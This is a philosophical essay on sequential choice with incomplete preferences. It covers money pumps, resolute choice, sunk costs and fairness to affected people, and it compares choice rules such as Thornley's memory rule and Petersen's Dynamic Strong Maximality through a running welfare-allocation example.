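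Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, objects to arguments of this kind for resisting temptation, which she understands as a temporary change in preferences. Defenders of these arguments judge actions by the agent's preferences over outcomes, and Thoma argues that the arguments fail by this standard. If the right standard is instead the agent's more basic desires, a preference formed under temptation may misrepresent what the agent wants. Resisting is then straightforwardly rational, and except in a special case the agent needs no separate argument for resolve.

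Her objection concerns agents whose preferences change so that they conflict with their plans, but the planner's ranking of B and C does not change between node 1 and node 2.

### Keeping a plan without opposing a preference

Resolute choice demands much more of someone with cyclic preferences. Gustafsson imagines a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. When she tastes no difference, she prefers less sugar. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three. So she prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

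Suppose she has a cup with one lump, and a waiter offers to let her keep it for a small fee. If she declines, he will offer to exchange it for a cup with two lumps, and if she declines again, for one with three. She would accept three lumps at the end. Knowing this, she would accept two lumps at the second offer, because she prefers two to three. Declining the first offer would therefore get her two lumps, and she would rather pay the fee and keep one. So she pays for a cup that she could have kept for free by declining all three offers.

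She can escape by resolving to decline every offer, but then she must turn down three lumps when she prefers them. Gustafsson considers this irrational because her preferences should already reflect everything she cares about, including any value she sees in keeping to plans, so she would be acting against her overall judgement. She can't defend the choice by saying the plan served her ends when she adopted it, because it no longer serves them once she prefers something else.

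The planner at node 2, by contrast, can carry out its plan without acting against any of its own preferences, because it does not rank C above B. Keeping to B gives person 2 six more units than C would and person 1 four fewer.

Gustafsson examines six versions of resolute choice, and the planner doesn't need what most of them offer. In one, the agent follows the plan against its preferences, as the coffee drinker would. In another, adopting a plan changes the agent's preferences, so a planner that had chosen B would come to rank it above C. Gustafsson replies that if agents must replace their preferences to avoid exploitation, the original preferences still seem irrational.

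A plan might instead remove the agent's ability to do anything else. Gustafsson finds this implausible, since people can evidently still break their plans. A ministry could get the legislature to outlaw C, but that adds a new option at node 1 and so changes the decision problem. The new option might also have such serious drawbacks that the ministry would be irrational to choose it.

Two other versions of resolute choice make the agent care about keeping its plans. One gives the agent a preference about its preferences. Gustafsson thinks this adds nothing, because the agent's ordinary preferences should already cover everything it cares about. The other counts whether the agent kept its plan as part of each outcome. He rejects this because merely having adopted a plan in the past gives the agent no reason to care about it now.

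The remaining version, the Conservative Approach, suits a ranking with gaps. The agent follows its plan unless it prefers to abandon it. This does not help the coffee drinker, but it leads the planner to B. Gustafsson accepts that if rationality required this approach, his argument for completeness from the Precaution Money Pump would fail. In that money pump, the planner gives up welfare to guard against its own later choices.

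If the approach is only a habit, it is consistent with Gustafsson's theory. Decision-Tree Separability permits both B and C at node 2, so a planner that always keeps to its plans in such cases never chooses irrationally. Gustafsson and the defenders of resolute choice disagree about whether a planner that breaks its plan and takes C has made a mistake.

### Whether the loss of A is a sunk cost

Gustafsson sees no mistake in breaking the plan. His argument is about the last node of the Precaution Money Pump, but it applies equally here. A planner that set out for B never preferred B to C. It refused to plan for C only because C is worse than A, and at node 2 it can no longer have A. Taking C may make its decision to give up A look irrational, but that does not affect the choice it has now, because the loss of A is a sunk cost, one it cannot recover whatever it does next.

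The argument is clearer with two planners who must each choose between B and C for two people in the same situation. The first planner gave up A earlier, and the second never had that option. The second may choose C, which gives person 1 four extra units. If resolute choice is a requirement, the first may not, although the choice would have the same effects on the same kinds of people.

A planner that keeps to B does not commit the sunk-cost fallacy. A company commits it by finishing a factory that will lose money from now on, merely because it has already spent so much. The company chooses something worse because of the past. B is not worse than C, so the planner gives up nothing better by taking A into account. If it may toss a coin to choose between B and C, it may also base the choice on its own history.

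This reply defends the planner's freedom to keep to its plan but doesn't show that it must. The planner is required to do so only if the loss of A still matters at node 2. A defender of resolute choice can point out that although the planner cannot recover A, it can still prevent its choices from together leaving everyone worse off if it takes B instead of C. Gustafsson answers that being exploited is bad because one pays for something one could keep for free. Once one can no longer keep it for free, he thinks it is irrational to care, for its own sake, about having been exploited.

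### Whether a plan can settle what the ranking leaves open

Some philosophers defend plans for reasons unrelated to A. *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (Bratman, 2017) describes people as planning agents whose earlier, partial plans settle practical questions, rule out some solutions to later problems, and guide action. A ministry that treated every earlier decision as open could hardly hire staff or coordinate its departments.

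Sometimes a plan matters because acting on it has changed the situation. Cullity (2008), in *Decisions, Reasons and Rationality*, describes a shopper in a supermarket queue who notices that a better brand of toothpaste was five cents cheaper. Going back for it may no longer be worth the trouble. If preparing for B means that switching to C would now involve a loss of welfare, the planner may likewise have a reason to stay with B. Because C gives both people equal welfare, a loss of 0.67 units per person is enough to make B better. Smaller losses leave the two unranked, and a plan that has had no such effects needs another defence.

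Broome (2001), in *Are Intentions Reasons?*, argues that a plan is not itself a reason to carry it out. If it were, someone with no reason for or against an action could create a reason merely by deciding to do it, and since nothing counts against the action, she would then be obliged to do it. Broome credits Bratman with this "bootstrapping" objection. Cullity strengthens it with the case of a patient who decides to take a drug because he wrongly believes it will cure him. If deciding gave him a reason, there would be some mildly harmful drug that he ought not to take before his decision but ought to take afterwards, even though the decision was a mistake.

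If having planned for B were a strong enough reason to settle the choice between B and C, it would also prevent the planner from accepting small improvements for everyone. Suppose this reason counts in B's favour as much as some extra welfare for each person. C's total exceeds B's by 0.67 at a weight of 2/3 on person 1, so a reason worth half a unit per person would leave the two unranked. The reason would have to be worth at least 0.67 units per person to make B better than C. But the planner would then also keep B when offered (4.5, 14.5), which gives each person half a unit more.

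Cullity describes another way a decision can matter. In his example, he has to choose between a holiday in Melbourne and one in Tasmania, neither of which is better. After he decides on Tasmania, he has a reason to accept a map of Tasmania but not one of Melbourne. He had a decisive reason not to go to both places, so given that he is going to Tasmania, he no longer has a sufficient reason to go to Melbourne, even though his decision has not made Tasmania more attractive.

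The planner seems to be in a similar position. It had sufficient reason to give up A and would have sufficient reason to choose C over B, but it had a decisive reason not to do both. Having given up A, it might now lack sufficient reason to choose C. The cases differ, however, because the traveller would still face the inconvenience of visiting both places, whereas the planner's reason against doing both was that it could have A instead, which is no longer true. Cullity also assumes that the traveller will act on his decision if he does not change it. If he reopens the question, he can choose Melbourne again, just as the planner can reconsider C.

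### Abraham, and when to reconsider

Broome discusses incommensurable values through the biblical story of Abraham, whom God commands to sacrifice his son Isaac. Suppose Abraham cannot rank obeying God against saving Isaac. He can stay at home or set out for the mountain intending to obey. When he arrives he can still turn back, but Isaac will then know what his father meant to do and may never trust him again. Turning back is therefore worse than staying at home. Staying at home corresponds to A, the sacrifice to B, and turning back to C. Abraham can do what seems permissible at each stage and still end up with C when he could have had A.

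Broome denies that Abraham's intention gives him a reason to continue. According to the review *Practical Rationality and Preference*, Broome holds that an intention still has normative force unless the agent repudiates it. In 2013 he developed this idea into a principle called Persistence of Intention, which Altner (2021) sets out in *A counterfactual account of diachronic structural rationality*. The principle requires someone who intends to do something to go on intending it unless she reconsiders, or comes to believe that she has done it or cannot do it.

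Under Broome's principle, Abraham would be open to criticism if he turned back because he had forgotten his purpose, but not if he reconsidered at the foot of the mountain and decided to go home. A planner that follows the principle can't move from B to C through forgetfulness, but it can do so deliberately.

Altner thinks rationality must require more. He considers a student, based on Jean-Paul Sartre's example, who cannot rank joining the French resistance against caring for her mother. One morning she decides to join, but by evening she regrets it and changes her mind. She changes it again the next day, and so on until it is too late to do either. She satisfies Persistence of Intention because she reconsiders each time. Broome could say that constant deliberation takes time and effort and that she ought to stop, but a fixed intention never to reconsider would be a mistake if her mother's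 health suddenly got much worse.

Altner proposes that someone should reconsider an intention in light of new information if and only if that information would have changed her overall assessment when she first deliberated. The planner knew at node 1 that giving up A would make it unavailable later, so A's absence at node 2 is not new information. By this rule, the planner has no reason to reconsider B and should not take C.

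New information can change this. Suppose the planner learns at node 2 that B would give person 1 only 2 units, so B is really (2, 14). B's total is then 14 − 12w, where w is the weight on person 1, and it is no more than A's total of 10 at every admissible weight. The planner would have kept A if it had known this, so it should now reconsider. It still cannot rank (2, 14) against C and may take either. If it takes C, everyone ends up with less than under A, but the planner gave up A because of a mistake about the facts.

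Gauthier's test for keeping to a plan must be weakened before it can help the planner. Altner quotes his condition that the agent may reasonably expect to do *better* by continuing than she would have expected to do had she never adopted the plan. Without its plan for B, the planner would have kept A, and B is not better than A, so the plan fails the test. If continuing only has to be no *worse*, the plan for B passes and a plan that ends in C fails. This weaker test gives the planner the right answer, but using it requires assuming that A is still relevant at node 2, which Gustafsson denies.

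Bratman has tried to find a position between sophistication and resolve. According to Alberts, in *Bratman on Intending*, Bratman objected in 1999 that resolute agents cannot respond to a new evaluation of their options, and that a theory of sophisticated choice cannot explain why people should sometimes keep an intention despite their present evaluation. His alternative is, roughly, that an agent should keep to a plan if it will later be glad that it did and would regret giving up. But a planner that takes C has reason to regret only that it gave up A.

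In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman says that the practical benefits of planning do not fully explain why its norms apply in a particular case. He also appeals to self-governance, people's ability to direct their own lives over time as well as at each moment. A planner that drifts from A to C may choose freely at every node without governing its overall course. This describes well what the planner lacks, but someone who doubts that the past matters may also doubt that a planner has to govern itself over time.

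Thoma argues that the core requirements of orthodox decision theory, including complete and transitive preferences, apply only to agents who want their dispositions to choose to be stable over time and across contexts. She starts from the idea that agents have basic desires about simpler features of outcomes, and that several preference rankings may be permissible given those desires. In the planner's case, the basic desires could concern each person's welfare, and each admissible weight would give a permissible ranking. A planner that wants stability then has a reason not to act as if person 1 counted for 1/3 at node 1 and for 2/3 at node 2. If it doesn't want stability, instrumental rationality constrains it less. Public bodies usually have a reason to want stability, because people plan around what they expect to receive.

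### Judging one moment at a time

Brian Hedden and Sarah Moss hold that rationality applies to an agent only at a single moment. What someone ought to do now depends on her present beliefs and preferences, and her earlier choices matter only through what she now believes about them. On this view, a sequence of choices can leave everyone worse off even if none of the choices is irrational.

Hedden argues that a sequence of choices is not an option for anyone. The planner can decide at node 1 to give up A, but it cannot yet make the choice it will face at node 2. Its loss is like that of several people who each act sensibly but together do badly. Moss defends a similar view for agents whose attitudes leave it indeterminate what they should do. Such an agent may settle the matter one way, act on that, and later change its mind.

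The general approach is common. Altner observes that philosophers who explain rationality by requirements typically favour requirements on a person's attitudes at a single time. In a 2015 article listed in his *Publications to 5 July 2023*, Broome argues that rationality requires certain things of us at a time, whereas the rules for reasoning over time are permissions.

Hedden and Gustafsson agree that a sequence of choices is irrational only if at least one choice in it is irrational. Gustafsson takes the sequence to be irrational and looks for the irrational choice. Hedden can instead argue that if giving up A was reasonable on the planner's evidence and taking C was reasonable at node 2, the sequence was not irrational.

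This view does not excuse every loss. A planner that gives up A when it expects to take C, or thinks the chance of C is at least 25%, makes a mistake at node 1, because it chooses something worse by its own ranking. Suppose it has already gone from A to B to C and now considers exchanging (8, 8) for (2, 12), knowing that an offer of (6, 6) will follow. It took the worse allocation last time, so it has some reason to expect to do so again. A planner that learns from its record therefore cannot repeat the cycle for long without making this mistake, even if we judge it only by its present state of mind.

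On this view, we cannot criticise a planner for a loss that was unlikely when the planner took the risk. This seems right for a single unlucky planner, but it is less satisfying for Altner's student, whose changes of mind would each be faultless until she could no longer act on either decision.

These positions disagree about where the mistake lies, and each has to give up a premise that the others accept:

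| Position | Giving up A for B and then taking C | Premise it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Gustafsson | The mistake was giving up A | That a rational ranking may have gaps |
| Resolute choice as a requirement | Taking C was a mistake | Decision-Tree Separability |
| Rabinowicz's suggestion | The sequence is irrational, though each choice may be rational | Rational Decomposition, which traces an irrational sequence to an irrational choice |
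| Rationality applies only to moments | There need be no mistake | That knowingly ending up with a worse version of what one gave up is irrational |
| Thoma | It is a mistake for a planner that wants stable dispositions | That the core requirements of decision theory bind every rational agent |

### When the loss falls on other people

Most of this debate concerns individuals who bear their own losses. Someone whose choices lead to a worse holiday can decide that the loss doesn't matter. The planner's choices leave two other people with 8 units each instead of 10, and the planner isn't entitled to decide for them that their loss doesn't matter.

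If the planner ends up with C, both people can complain that everyone could have had more. The planner cannot reply that someone else needed the welfare, because nobody gained. If it had stopped at B, only person 1 could complain. The planner could then answer that person 2's gain of four units outweighs person 1's loss of six at a weight it considers reasonable.

C is also harder to explain. To defend both moves by their weighted totals, the planner must give person 1 a weight below 2/5 for the first move and above 3/5 for the second. Each person can therefore object that the planner gave them less weight in the move that reduced their welfare. The planner might reply that it used no particular weight and picked a permissible option each time. That is consistent with maximality, but it is a poor answer to two people who both ended up worse off.

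They can still complain even if Hedden is right that every choice was rational, because people can expect an institution to take care that its separate decisions do not together harm everyone. This gives a planner a reason to avoid the route to C, one that an individual spending her own money may not have.

It is less clear that the complaint requires the planner to choose B at node 2, when A is no longer available. Compared with C, B gives person 2 six more units and person 1 four fewer. If the planner defends B on grounds of consistency, person 1 can object that this consistency leaves him worse off. Both people have the same objection to the whole route, but at node 2 person 1 wants C and person 2 wants B. The planner could have satisfied them both only at node 1, by keeping A or by giving it up with a reliable commitment to B that it could justify to person 1 at the time.

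Taking the complaint seriously also has a theoretical drawback. If the recipients have a claim against C because they could have had A, the planner can no longer describe an allocation by people's welfare alone. Gustafsson would deny that the earlier availability of A gives the planner a reason of rationality. A defender of the complaint can reply that it gives a reason of fairness to other people, which doesn't depend on whether the planner minds having been exploited.

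Successive officials face a difficulty that individuals do not. Luca Ferrero's *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality* describes an agent who continues to approve of a long activity and can therefore rely on her own future cooperation, so she needs to do only what the activity requires now, without setting up devices to control her later self. A minister who gives up A to get B has no such assurance if a successor will choose at node 2. The successor never formed the intention to get B, so Persistence of Intention does not apply to her, and failing to pursue B is not a failure of self-governance.

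The contrast with individuals is only partial. *The Politics of the Self* treats a person's stability over time as the counterpart of shared norms between people, because a person's earlier and later selves also interfere with one another. But someone who changes her mind still has to live with what her earlier self did, whereas a minister may leave office before the results arrive.

Collective decisions can bind officials in a way that private intentions don't. Cullity argues that when a group has to act together and its members disagree, fairness may require them to use an inclusive, impartial procedure and respect its result. The group then has a reason to carry out even a wrong decision. That reason comes from fairness, not from the mere fact of having decided, so this is not bootstrapping. If a legislature fairly adopted the plan to give up A and provide B, a minister who would have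 chosen C still has a reason to provide B.

An election can weaken officials' reason to respect the earlier decision. Suppose voters replace the government with one that campaigned for C over B. The new decision also comes from a fair procedure, and officials have at least as much reason to respect it as the old one. A state can then move from A to C while each government carries out the decision it has the best claim to make. One minister's resolve would not prevent this. The state would need a rule that outlasts its ministers and requires each of them to check which options earlier governments gave up.

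## Choice rules that remember what was turned down

The simplest way for a planner to take account of options it gave up earlier is never to choose an option worse than one it turned down. This rule stops the planner from exchanging A = (10, 10) for B = (4, 14) and then B for C = (8, 8). It works less well when benefits add up over time or chance determines which options are available. In those cases, the planner has to compare whole plans.

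### The memory rule

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed the memory rule in a debate about whether advanced AI systems would come to have complete preferences. He argues that money pumps give little reason to expect this, because an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid the losses by remembering what it turned down.

Suppose the planner gives up A for B and is then offered C. The planner refuses because C is worse than A, which it gave up earlier. This refusal is consistent with its ranking, because C is not better than B. The planner can still accept other offers, such as (9, 11), which it cannot rank against either A or B. However many exchanges it makes, it never holds an allocation worse than one it gave up, so it cannot complete the losing cycle.

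The planner doesn't need to remember every option it has refused. If it has turned down both A and C, it only needs to remember A, because anything worse than C is also worse than A.

To work in the Dual-Souring Money Pump, the rule must count as turned down every allocation that the planner could once have reached and no longer can. The planner first chooses between two nodes. One offers (9, 9) or B, and the other offers A or (3.5, 13.5). Going to the first node then counts as turning down A, which rules out (9, 9) and leaves B. If the rule counted only offers that the planner could have accepted on the spot, A would not count as turned down, and the planner could still take (9, 9).

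### Why the rule never opposes a preference

Thornley's proof that the rule never conflicts with the agent's preferences makes three assumptions. The agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which offers it will receive, and it can use backward induction. Suppose it can settle on X at node 1 or go to node 2, where it must choose between Y and Z:

1. If both Y and Z were worse than X, an agent with foresight would have settled on X. So if it goes to node 2, at least one of them is not worse than X.
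2. Suppose the rule then makes the agent act against a preference. It must forbid one option, say Y, for being worse than X, and leave only Z, although Z is worse than Y.
3. Z is worse than Y and Y is worse than X, so by transitivity Z is worse than X.
4. Both Y and Z are then worse than X, which contradicts step 1.

The argument extends to longer menus. Suppose the rule allows one option on the menu, but another is better. If the better option were worse than something the agent had turned down, the first option would be too, and the rule would not have allowed it. So the rule also allows the better option. Repeating this reasoning on a finite menu eventually leads to an allowed option that nothing on the menu beats.

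The proof needs foresight only to ensure that the rule allows at least one option. If the planner gave up A and then unexpectedly had to choose between (9, 9) and (8, 8), the rule would forbid both, and the planner would need another way to decide.

Transitivity matters more. Gustafsson's coffee drinker prefers one lump of sugar to two, two to three, and three to one. If she has turned down one lump and must now choose between two and three, the memory rule forbids two because she prefers one to two. She must then take three, although she prefers two. The rule therefore suits someone whose ranking has gaps but not someone whose preferences form a cycle.

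### The Precaution Money Pump with a memory

In Gustafsson's Precaution Money Pump, the planner starts with A and keeps it if it refuses four offers. A cautious planner accepts the first offer, (9, 9), because it fears what it might do later. The memory rule removes the choices it has most reason to fear:

| Node | Offers already turned down | New offer | What the memory rule allows |
|---|---|---|---|
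| 1 | None | (9, 9) | Accept or refuse |
| 2 | (9, 9) | (8, 8) | Refuse |
| 3 | (9, 9), (8, 8) | B = (4, 14) | Accept or refuse |
| 4 | (9, 9), (8, 8), B | (3.5, 13.5) | Refuse and keep A |

At node 4, the planner refuses (3.5, 13.5) because it is worse than B, so it keeps A. Node 3 is then a choice between A and B. At node 2, the planner must refuse (8, 8). Refusing the first offer therefore leads to A or B, neither of which is worse than (9, 9), so the planner no longer has a reason to accept a loss as a precaution. Under Gustafsson's precautionary rule, the planner must now refuse the first offer, because refusing might lead to something better and cannot lead to anything worse.

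A planner that compares expected welfare may still accept (9, 9). Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that it would take B at node 3. Refusing (9, 9) then gives expected welfare of (7, 12). The weighted total for refusing is 10.33 when the weight on person 1 is 1/3 and 8.67 when the weight is 2/3, while accepting gives 9 in both cases, so the planner cannot rank the two options. The same is true whenever the chance of taking B is above 37.5%. The memory rule cannot help at node 1 because the planner has not turned anything down yet.

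The planner can close this gap by also looking ahead and refusing to settle for an allocation if it could reach a better one by continuing. At node 1, it could reach A by refusing every offer, so it doesn't settle for (9, 9).

Looking forward also helps when an exchange makes a later improvement possible. Suppose the planner holds A and can exchange it for B, and then B for A+ = (10.5, 10.5). If it keeps A, each person gets half a unit less than under A+. The memory rule allows this because the planner has not turned down A+, but the forward-looking policy prevents it because A+ can still be reached.

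A simpler policy, exchanging one allocation for another only if the new one is better, fails in this case because the planner would keep A when offered B and never reach A+. The policy does protect the planner from drift, and the choices it produces can look inconsistent without doing harm. A planner that starts with B keeps B when offered A, and one that starts with C keeps C when offered B, yet any planner prefers A to C. The economist Michael Mandler argued in 2005 that intransitive choices can be rational for someone with incomplete preferences. For a public planner, though, the policy has a drawback that the memory rule avoids. It preserves whatever distribution people already have, so if the planner inherits B, person 1 stays at 4 even when A is on offer.

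If the planner refuses any allocation worse than one it has given up or one it can still reach, it ends up with an allocation that was maximal at the start. This works because those two groups include every allocation it could originally have reached. People discussing Thornley's proposal online call a version of this test the Caprice Rule. Under that rule, an agent avoids a series of exchanges if another available series leads to a result at least as high on each of the agent's rankings and higher on at least one.

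This test is more permissive than Hare's prospectism. For example, if the planner can reach A, B or (5, 13), it may choose (5, 13), even though that allocation does not come first under any admissible weight.

### Where no better option was turned down

The memory rule is harder to apply when the planner's choices add up instead of replacing each other. In the earlier example, the planner chooses between A and B in the first year and between B and C in the second. If it chooses B and then C, people's total welfare over the two years is (12, 22), whereas A and then B would have given them (14, 24).

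The planner could apply the memory rule to each year's benefits separately. Having turned down A in the first year, it would refuse C in the second. But this works only if the choice between A and B comes first. Suppose instead that the planner chooses C over B in the first year and B over A in the second. The rule permits the second choice because the only option the planner has turned down before is B, and B is not worse than itself. Both choices are therefore permitted, and the combined welfare is again (12, 22).

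Comparing years separately can also forbid too much. Suppose that in a year with a large budget, the planner chooses (14, 24) over (20, 20), although it cannot rank the two. In a later year with a smaller budget, it can provide B or C. The rule forbids both because they are worse than (20, 20), even though either would add to what everybody already has.

The planner could instead compare running totals. After the first year, it has turned down a total of (10, 10). Neither of the second-year totals, (8, 28) and (12, 22), is worse than that, so the rule permits both and does not prevent the loss.

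To get the right answer, the planner has to compare totals across both years. By choosing B in the first year, it gave up the chance of (14, 24), and (12, 22) is worse. It can then refuse C, but it is now comparing one two-year plan with another rather than comparing C with a single option it turned down.

Two separate offices that decide on the same day face the same problem. Neither has turned down an option better than the one it chose, so neither can detect the loss from its own records.

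Remembering rejected options may not help when chance determines which options are available. In the earlier coin example, choosing B after heads and C after tails gives both people less expected welfare than choosing A after heads and B after tails. But A is available only after heads and C only after tails, and the planner makes just one choice after the coin lands, so it has no earlier rejection to remember.

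### Strong Maximality and Suzumura consistency

Thornley's test treats whole plans much as maximality treats options: it eliminates any plan if another is better. In *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015), Richard Bradley proposes a stricter rule for agents whose rankings may be intransitive as well as incomplete.

His example is a teacher who knows her students' marks only within a range:

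| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher regards two students as on a par in a subject if their ranges overlap. She ranks Ann above Bob, because Ann is clearly better at maths and their English ranges overlap. Carol is clearly better than Bob at maths and clearly worse at English, so the teacher ranks them equally. Ann's and Carol's ranges overlap in both subjects, and she leaves them unranked. Transitivity would require her to rank Ann above Carol, since Ann is ranked above Bob and Bob is ranked equally with Carol. Richard Bradley thinks she may draw that conclusion but doesn't have to.

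Exchanging the teacher's two labels would not restore transitivity, even if, as one could object, Ann and Carol look more like equals than Bob and Carol do. Carol would then be level with Ann, who is above Bob, but Carol and Bob would be unranked.

If the teacher has to pick one of the three for a prize, maximality permits her to choose Ann or Carol, because nobody ranks above either. Richard Bradley objects that this treats equals differently. The teacher rejects Bob because of Ann but may choose Carol, whom she ranks as Bob's equal. His rule, Strong Maximality, eliminates options in stages:

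1. Eliminate every option to which another option on the menu is better.
2. Eliminate any remaining option that is exactly as good as one already eliminated.
3. Repeat the second step until nothing more drops out, and choose any option that remains.

The teacher eliminates Bob in the first step and Carol in the second, so only Ann remains.

This procedure can eliminate every option if the ranking contains a cycle in which each option is at least as good as the next and at least one is strictly better. Suppose X is better than Y, Y is exactly as good as Z, and Z is exactly as good as X. The first step eliminates Y because X is better. The second eliminates Z because it is as good as Y, and then X because it is as good as Z. Suzumura consistency rules out such cycles. Richard Bradley proves that Strong Maximality leaves at least one option on every finite menu if and only if the preferences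 are Suzumura-consistent.

An incomplete ranking can be extended to a complete and transitive one exactly when it is Suzumura-consistent. If the ranking is already complete, Suzumura consistency makes it transitive. Richard Bradley considers it the right condition for incomplete preferences for these two reasons, and because it rules out the cycles behind ordinary money pumps. It does not, however, prevent an agent from drifting between options that the ranking leaves uncompared.

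Richard Bradley shows that Strong Maximality and maximality permit the same choices whenever a ranking is transitive, as the planner's is. In the running example, no two different allocations are equally good, so the second step never eliminates anything. When B and C are the only options, both remain, and the planner may still exchange B for C.

This trouble arises because a principle called Set Expansion fails. Under this principle, if two options are both permissible on a menu, adding further options cannot make only one of them impermissible. Suppose B and C are both permissible when they are the only options, but adding A makes C impermissible and leaves B permissible. A planner that looks only at the smaller menu therefore misses a reason against C that was visible on the larger one.

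The reverse principle, Set Contraction, does hold. An option that is permissible on a larger menu stays permissible when other options disappear. If the planner may choose B from A, B and C, it may also choose B when A is gone. A plan that is acceptable at the start therefore remains acceptable while the planner carries it out, at least when no chance events are involved. The planner only has to avoid plans that become acceptable because a better one has disappeared.

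### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, adds a condition that deals with those plans. The work is part of research on AI systems with incomplete preferences, but its results apply to any agent that chooses between plans. Under Dynamic Strong Maximality, a plan is acceptable at a node if it meets two conditions:

- **(a)** The plan is strongly maximal among those still available.
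- **(b)** No other plan that meets condition (a) has a better claim based on how the agent judged the plans earlier.

Petersen summarises the second condition as requiring that no other currently acceptable plan strictly dominated the plan in question earlier. Taken literally, this wording is too weak to stop the planner from moving from A to C. After the planner gives up A, the remaining plans lead to B or C, and both meet condition (a). The planner could then take C, because only A dominated it and A is no longer available.

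But Petersen also proves that an agent using the rule never accepts a plan that its past self would have rejected. This requires condition (b) to compare plans by whether they were acceptable earlier. A plan fails (b) if it was unacceptable earlier and another plan that now meets condition (a) was acceptable. At the start, the plan for B was acceptable and the plan for C was not, so the planner must take B.

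Condition (b) is used only to choose between plans that meet condition (a), so it never requires the agent to choose a plan it now considers worse. But like the memory rule, condition (b) makes the choice depend on rejected options, which Gustafsson regards as giving weight to a sunk cost.

The two rules differ after a mistake. Suppose the planner gives up both A and B and can now get only (9, 9) or (8, 8). The memory rule forbids both outcomes because they are worse than A. Under Dynamic Strong Maximality, (8, 8) fails condition (a) because (9, 9) is better. The plan leading to (9, 9) meets condition (a), and it also meets condition (b) because no other plan meets (a). The planner therefore takes (9, 9) without needing a separate rule for such cases.

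When there are no chance events, the rule prevents drift. If the planner begins with an acceptable plan, Set Contraction ensures that the plan still meets condition (a) at every node along the way. Because that plan was acceptable at the start, condition (b) then excludes any plan that was not. The planner may switch plans, but only to another that was acceptable at the start. In the running example, it can set out for B or keep A, but it cannot end up with C.

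### What Petersen proves for different agents

Petersen divides protection from money pumps into two parts. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss, and opportunistic if it also never accepts a sure loss, or misses a sure gain, when its preferences merely permit it to. The results assume Suzumura-consistent preferences and depend on how the agent plans:

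| Agent | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Strong Maximality | Unexploitable when there are no chance events |
| Naive | Dynamic Strong Maximality | Without chance events, reaches exactly the outcomes that were strongly maximal at the start |
| Naive | Dynamic Strong Maximality | With chance events, keeps to plans that were acceptable at the start, if the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it |
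| Sophisticated | Strong Maximality | Not guaranteed to be opportunistic |
| Sophisticated | Dynamic Strong Maximality | Without chance events, reaches an outcome that was strongly maximal at the start |
| Sophisticated | Dynamic Strong Maximality | With chance events, keeps to plans that were acceptable at the start, even if probabilities depend on later plans |

The result for myopic agents is consistent with Gustafsson's claim that the Precaution Money Pump is forcing, because the pump forces a planner to accept (9, 9) only if the planner looks ahead and distrusts its own later choices. A myopic planner compares each offer with A, so it refuses (9, 9) and (8, 8). It may then take B, or refuse B and take (3.5, 13.5), or keep A. The only possible loss is ending up with (3.5, 13.5) after refusing B, and nothing forces the planner to do that.

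A naive planner that uses ordinary Strong Maximality can still end up at C. Under condition (b), the planner takes its earlier judgement into account each time it plans again, so it can avoid the loss without predicting or restricting its own later choices.

Sophisticated agents use backward induction, which gives no single prediction when several later choices are permissible. Petersen adopts a method that Wlodek Rabinowicz proposed in 1995. The agent splits the decision problem into one version for each permissible later choice, solves each version as if that choice were certain, and then selects the best solution. In the Single-Souring Money Pump, one version assumes that the planner will take (9, 9) at node 2, and the other assumes that it will take B. The first version leads the planner to keep A and the second permits A or B, so the planner ends up with A or B.

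This method works in that case but not for every Suzumura-consistent agent. Suppose the teacher prefers Bob to Carol instead of ranking them equally, but still prefers Ann to Bob and leaves Ann and Carol unranked. She can give the prize to Carol now, or wait and choose between Ann and Bob. If she waits, she will choose Ann. Backward induction therefore drops Bob and leaves her comparing Carol with Ann. Since she cannot rank those two, she may choose Carol, even though she could have waited and chosen Bob, whom she prefers to Carol.

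When all three students are available, Strong Maximality permits only Ann. Backward induction does not give this result because it has already eliminated Bob when the teacher compares Ann with Carol. Under Dynamic Strong Maximality, condition (b) excludes Carol because at the start, when all three were available, the plan for Ann was acceptable and the plan for Carol was not.

A planner with transitive preferences cannot make the teacher's mistake. If Ann is better than Bob and Bob is better than Carol, then Ann is better than Carol. More generally, if one allocation is worse than another, it is worse than some allocation that nothing on the whole menu beats. Backward induction with splitting never eliminates that unbeaten allocation, so when there are no chance events, the planner can use it to reject the worse one. The negative result therefore matters more for agents with intransitive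 preferences than for a planner that compares weighted totals.

The restriction on naive agents matters when somebody else reacts to the agent's plans. A donor might be more likely to fund a programme in the first year if it expects the planner to choose B in the second. Once the donor has paid, a planner that evaluates its plans afresh no longer considers how they affected the donation. Petersen's example is a sequential version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which somebody has predicted the agent's choice. Sophisticated agents using Dynamic Strong Maximality keep to acceptable plans even then.

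A resolute agent chooses a strongly maximal plan at the start and carries it out, so it is easy to prove that it never ends up following a plan that another plan beats. Petersen's results show that a planner can have the same protection without binding itself to one plan or ever acting against its preferences.

A rule could provide this protection by forbidding far too much. For example, a planner that always kept A would be protected but could never choose B. Petersen's later paper, *Dynamic choice without the completeness axiom*, characterises the most permissive preference-based choice rule for agents whose preferences are incomplete but transitive. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists the paper as forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*.

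### Comparing whole plans

When benefits add up over two years, only one of the planner's four plans, B then C, is worse than another. If the planner chooses B in the first year, B and C are unranked in the second, but condition (b) excludes C because only B completes a plan that was acceptable at the start. If the two choices come in the opposite order and the planner chooses C in the first year, it must choose A in the second. The order no longer affects which combined outcomes the planner can reach.

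Comparing plans also allows the planner to reject the bad policy before the coin toss:

| Policy | Expected welfare | Total at weight 1/3 | Total at weight 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A if heads, B if tails | (7, 12) | 10.33 | 8.67 |
| A if heads, C if tails | (9, 9) | 9 | 9 |
| B if either | (4, 14) | 10.67 | 7.33 |
| B if heads, C if tails | (6, 11) | 9.33 | 7.67 |

The planner may choose any of the first three policies but not the last.

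After the toss, the planner still has to remember which policy it chose. Choosing B after heads is part of one acceptable policy, "B if either", and choosing C after tails is part of another, "A if heads, C if tails". A planner that checks only whether its choice belongs to *some* acceptable policy could therefore be willing to choose B after heads and C after tails, which is the policy it rejected.

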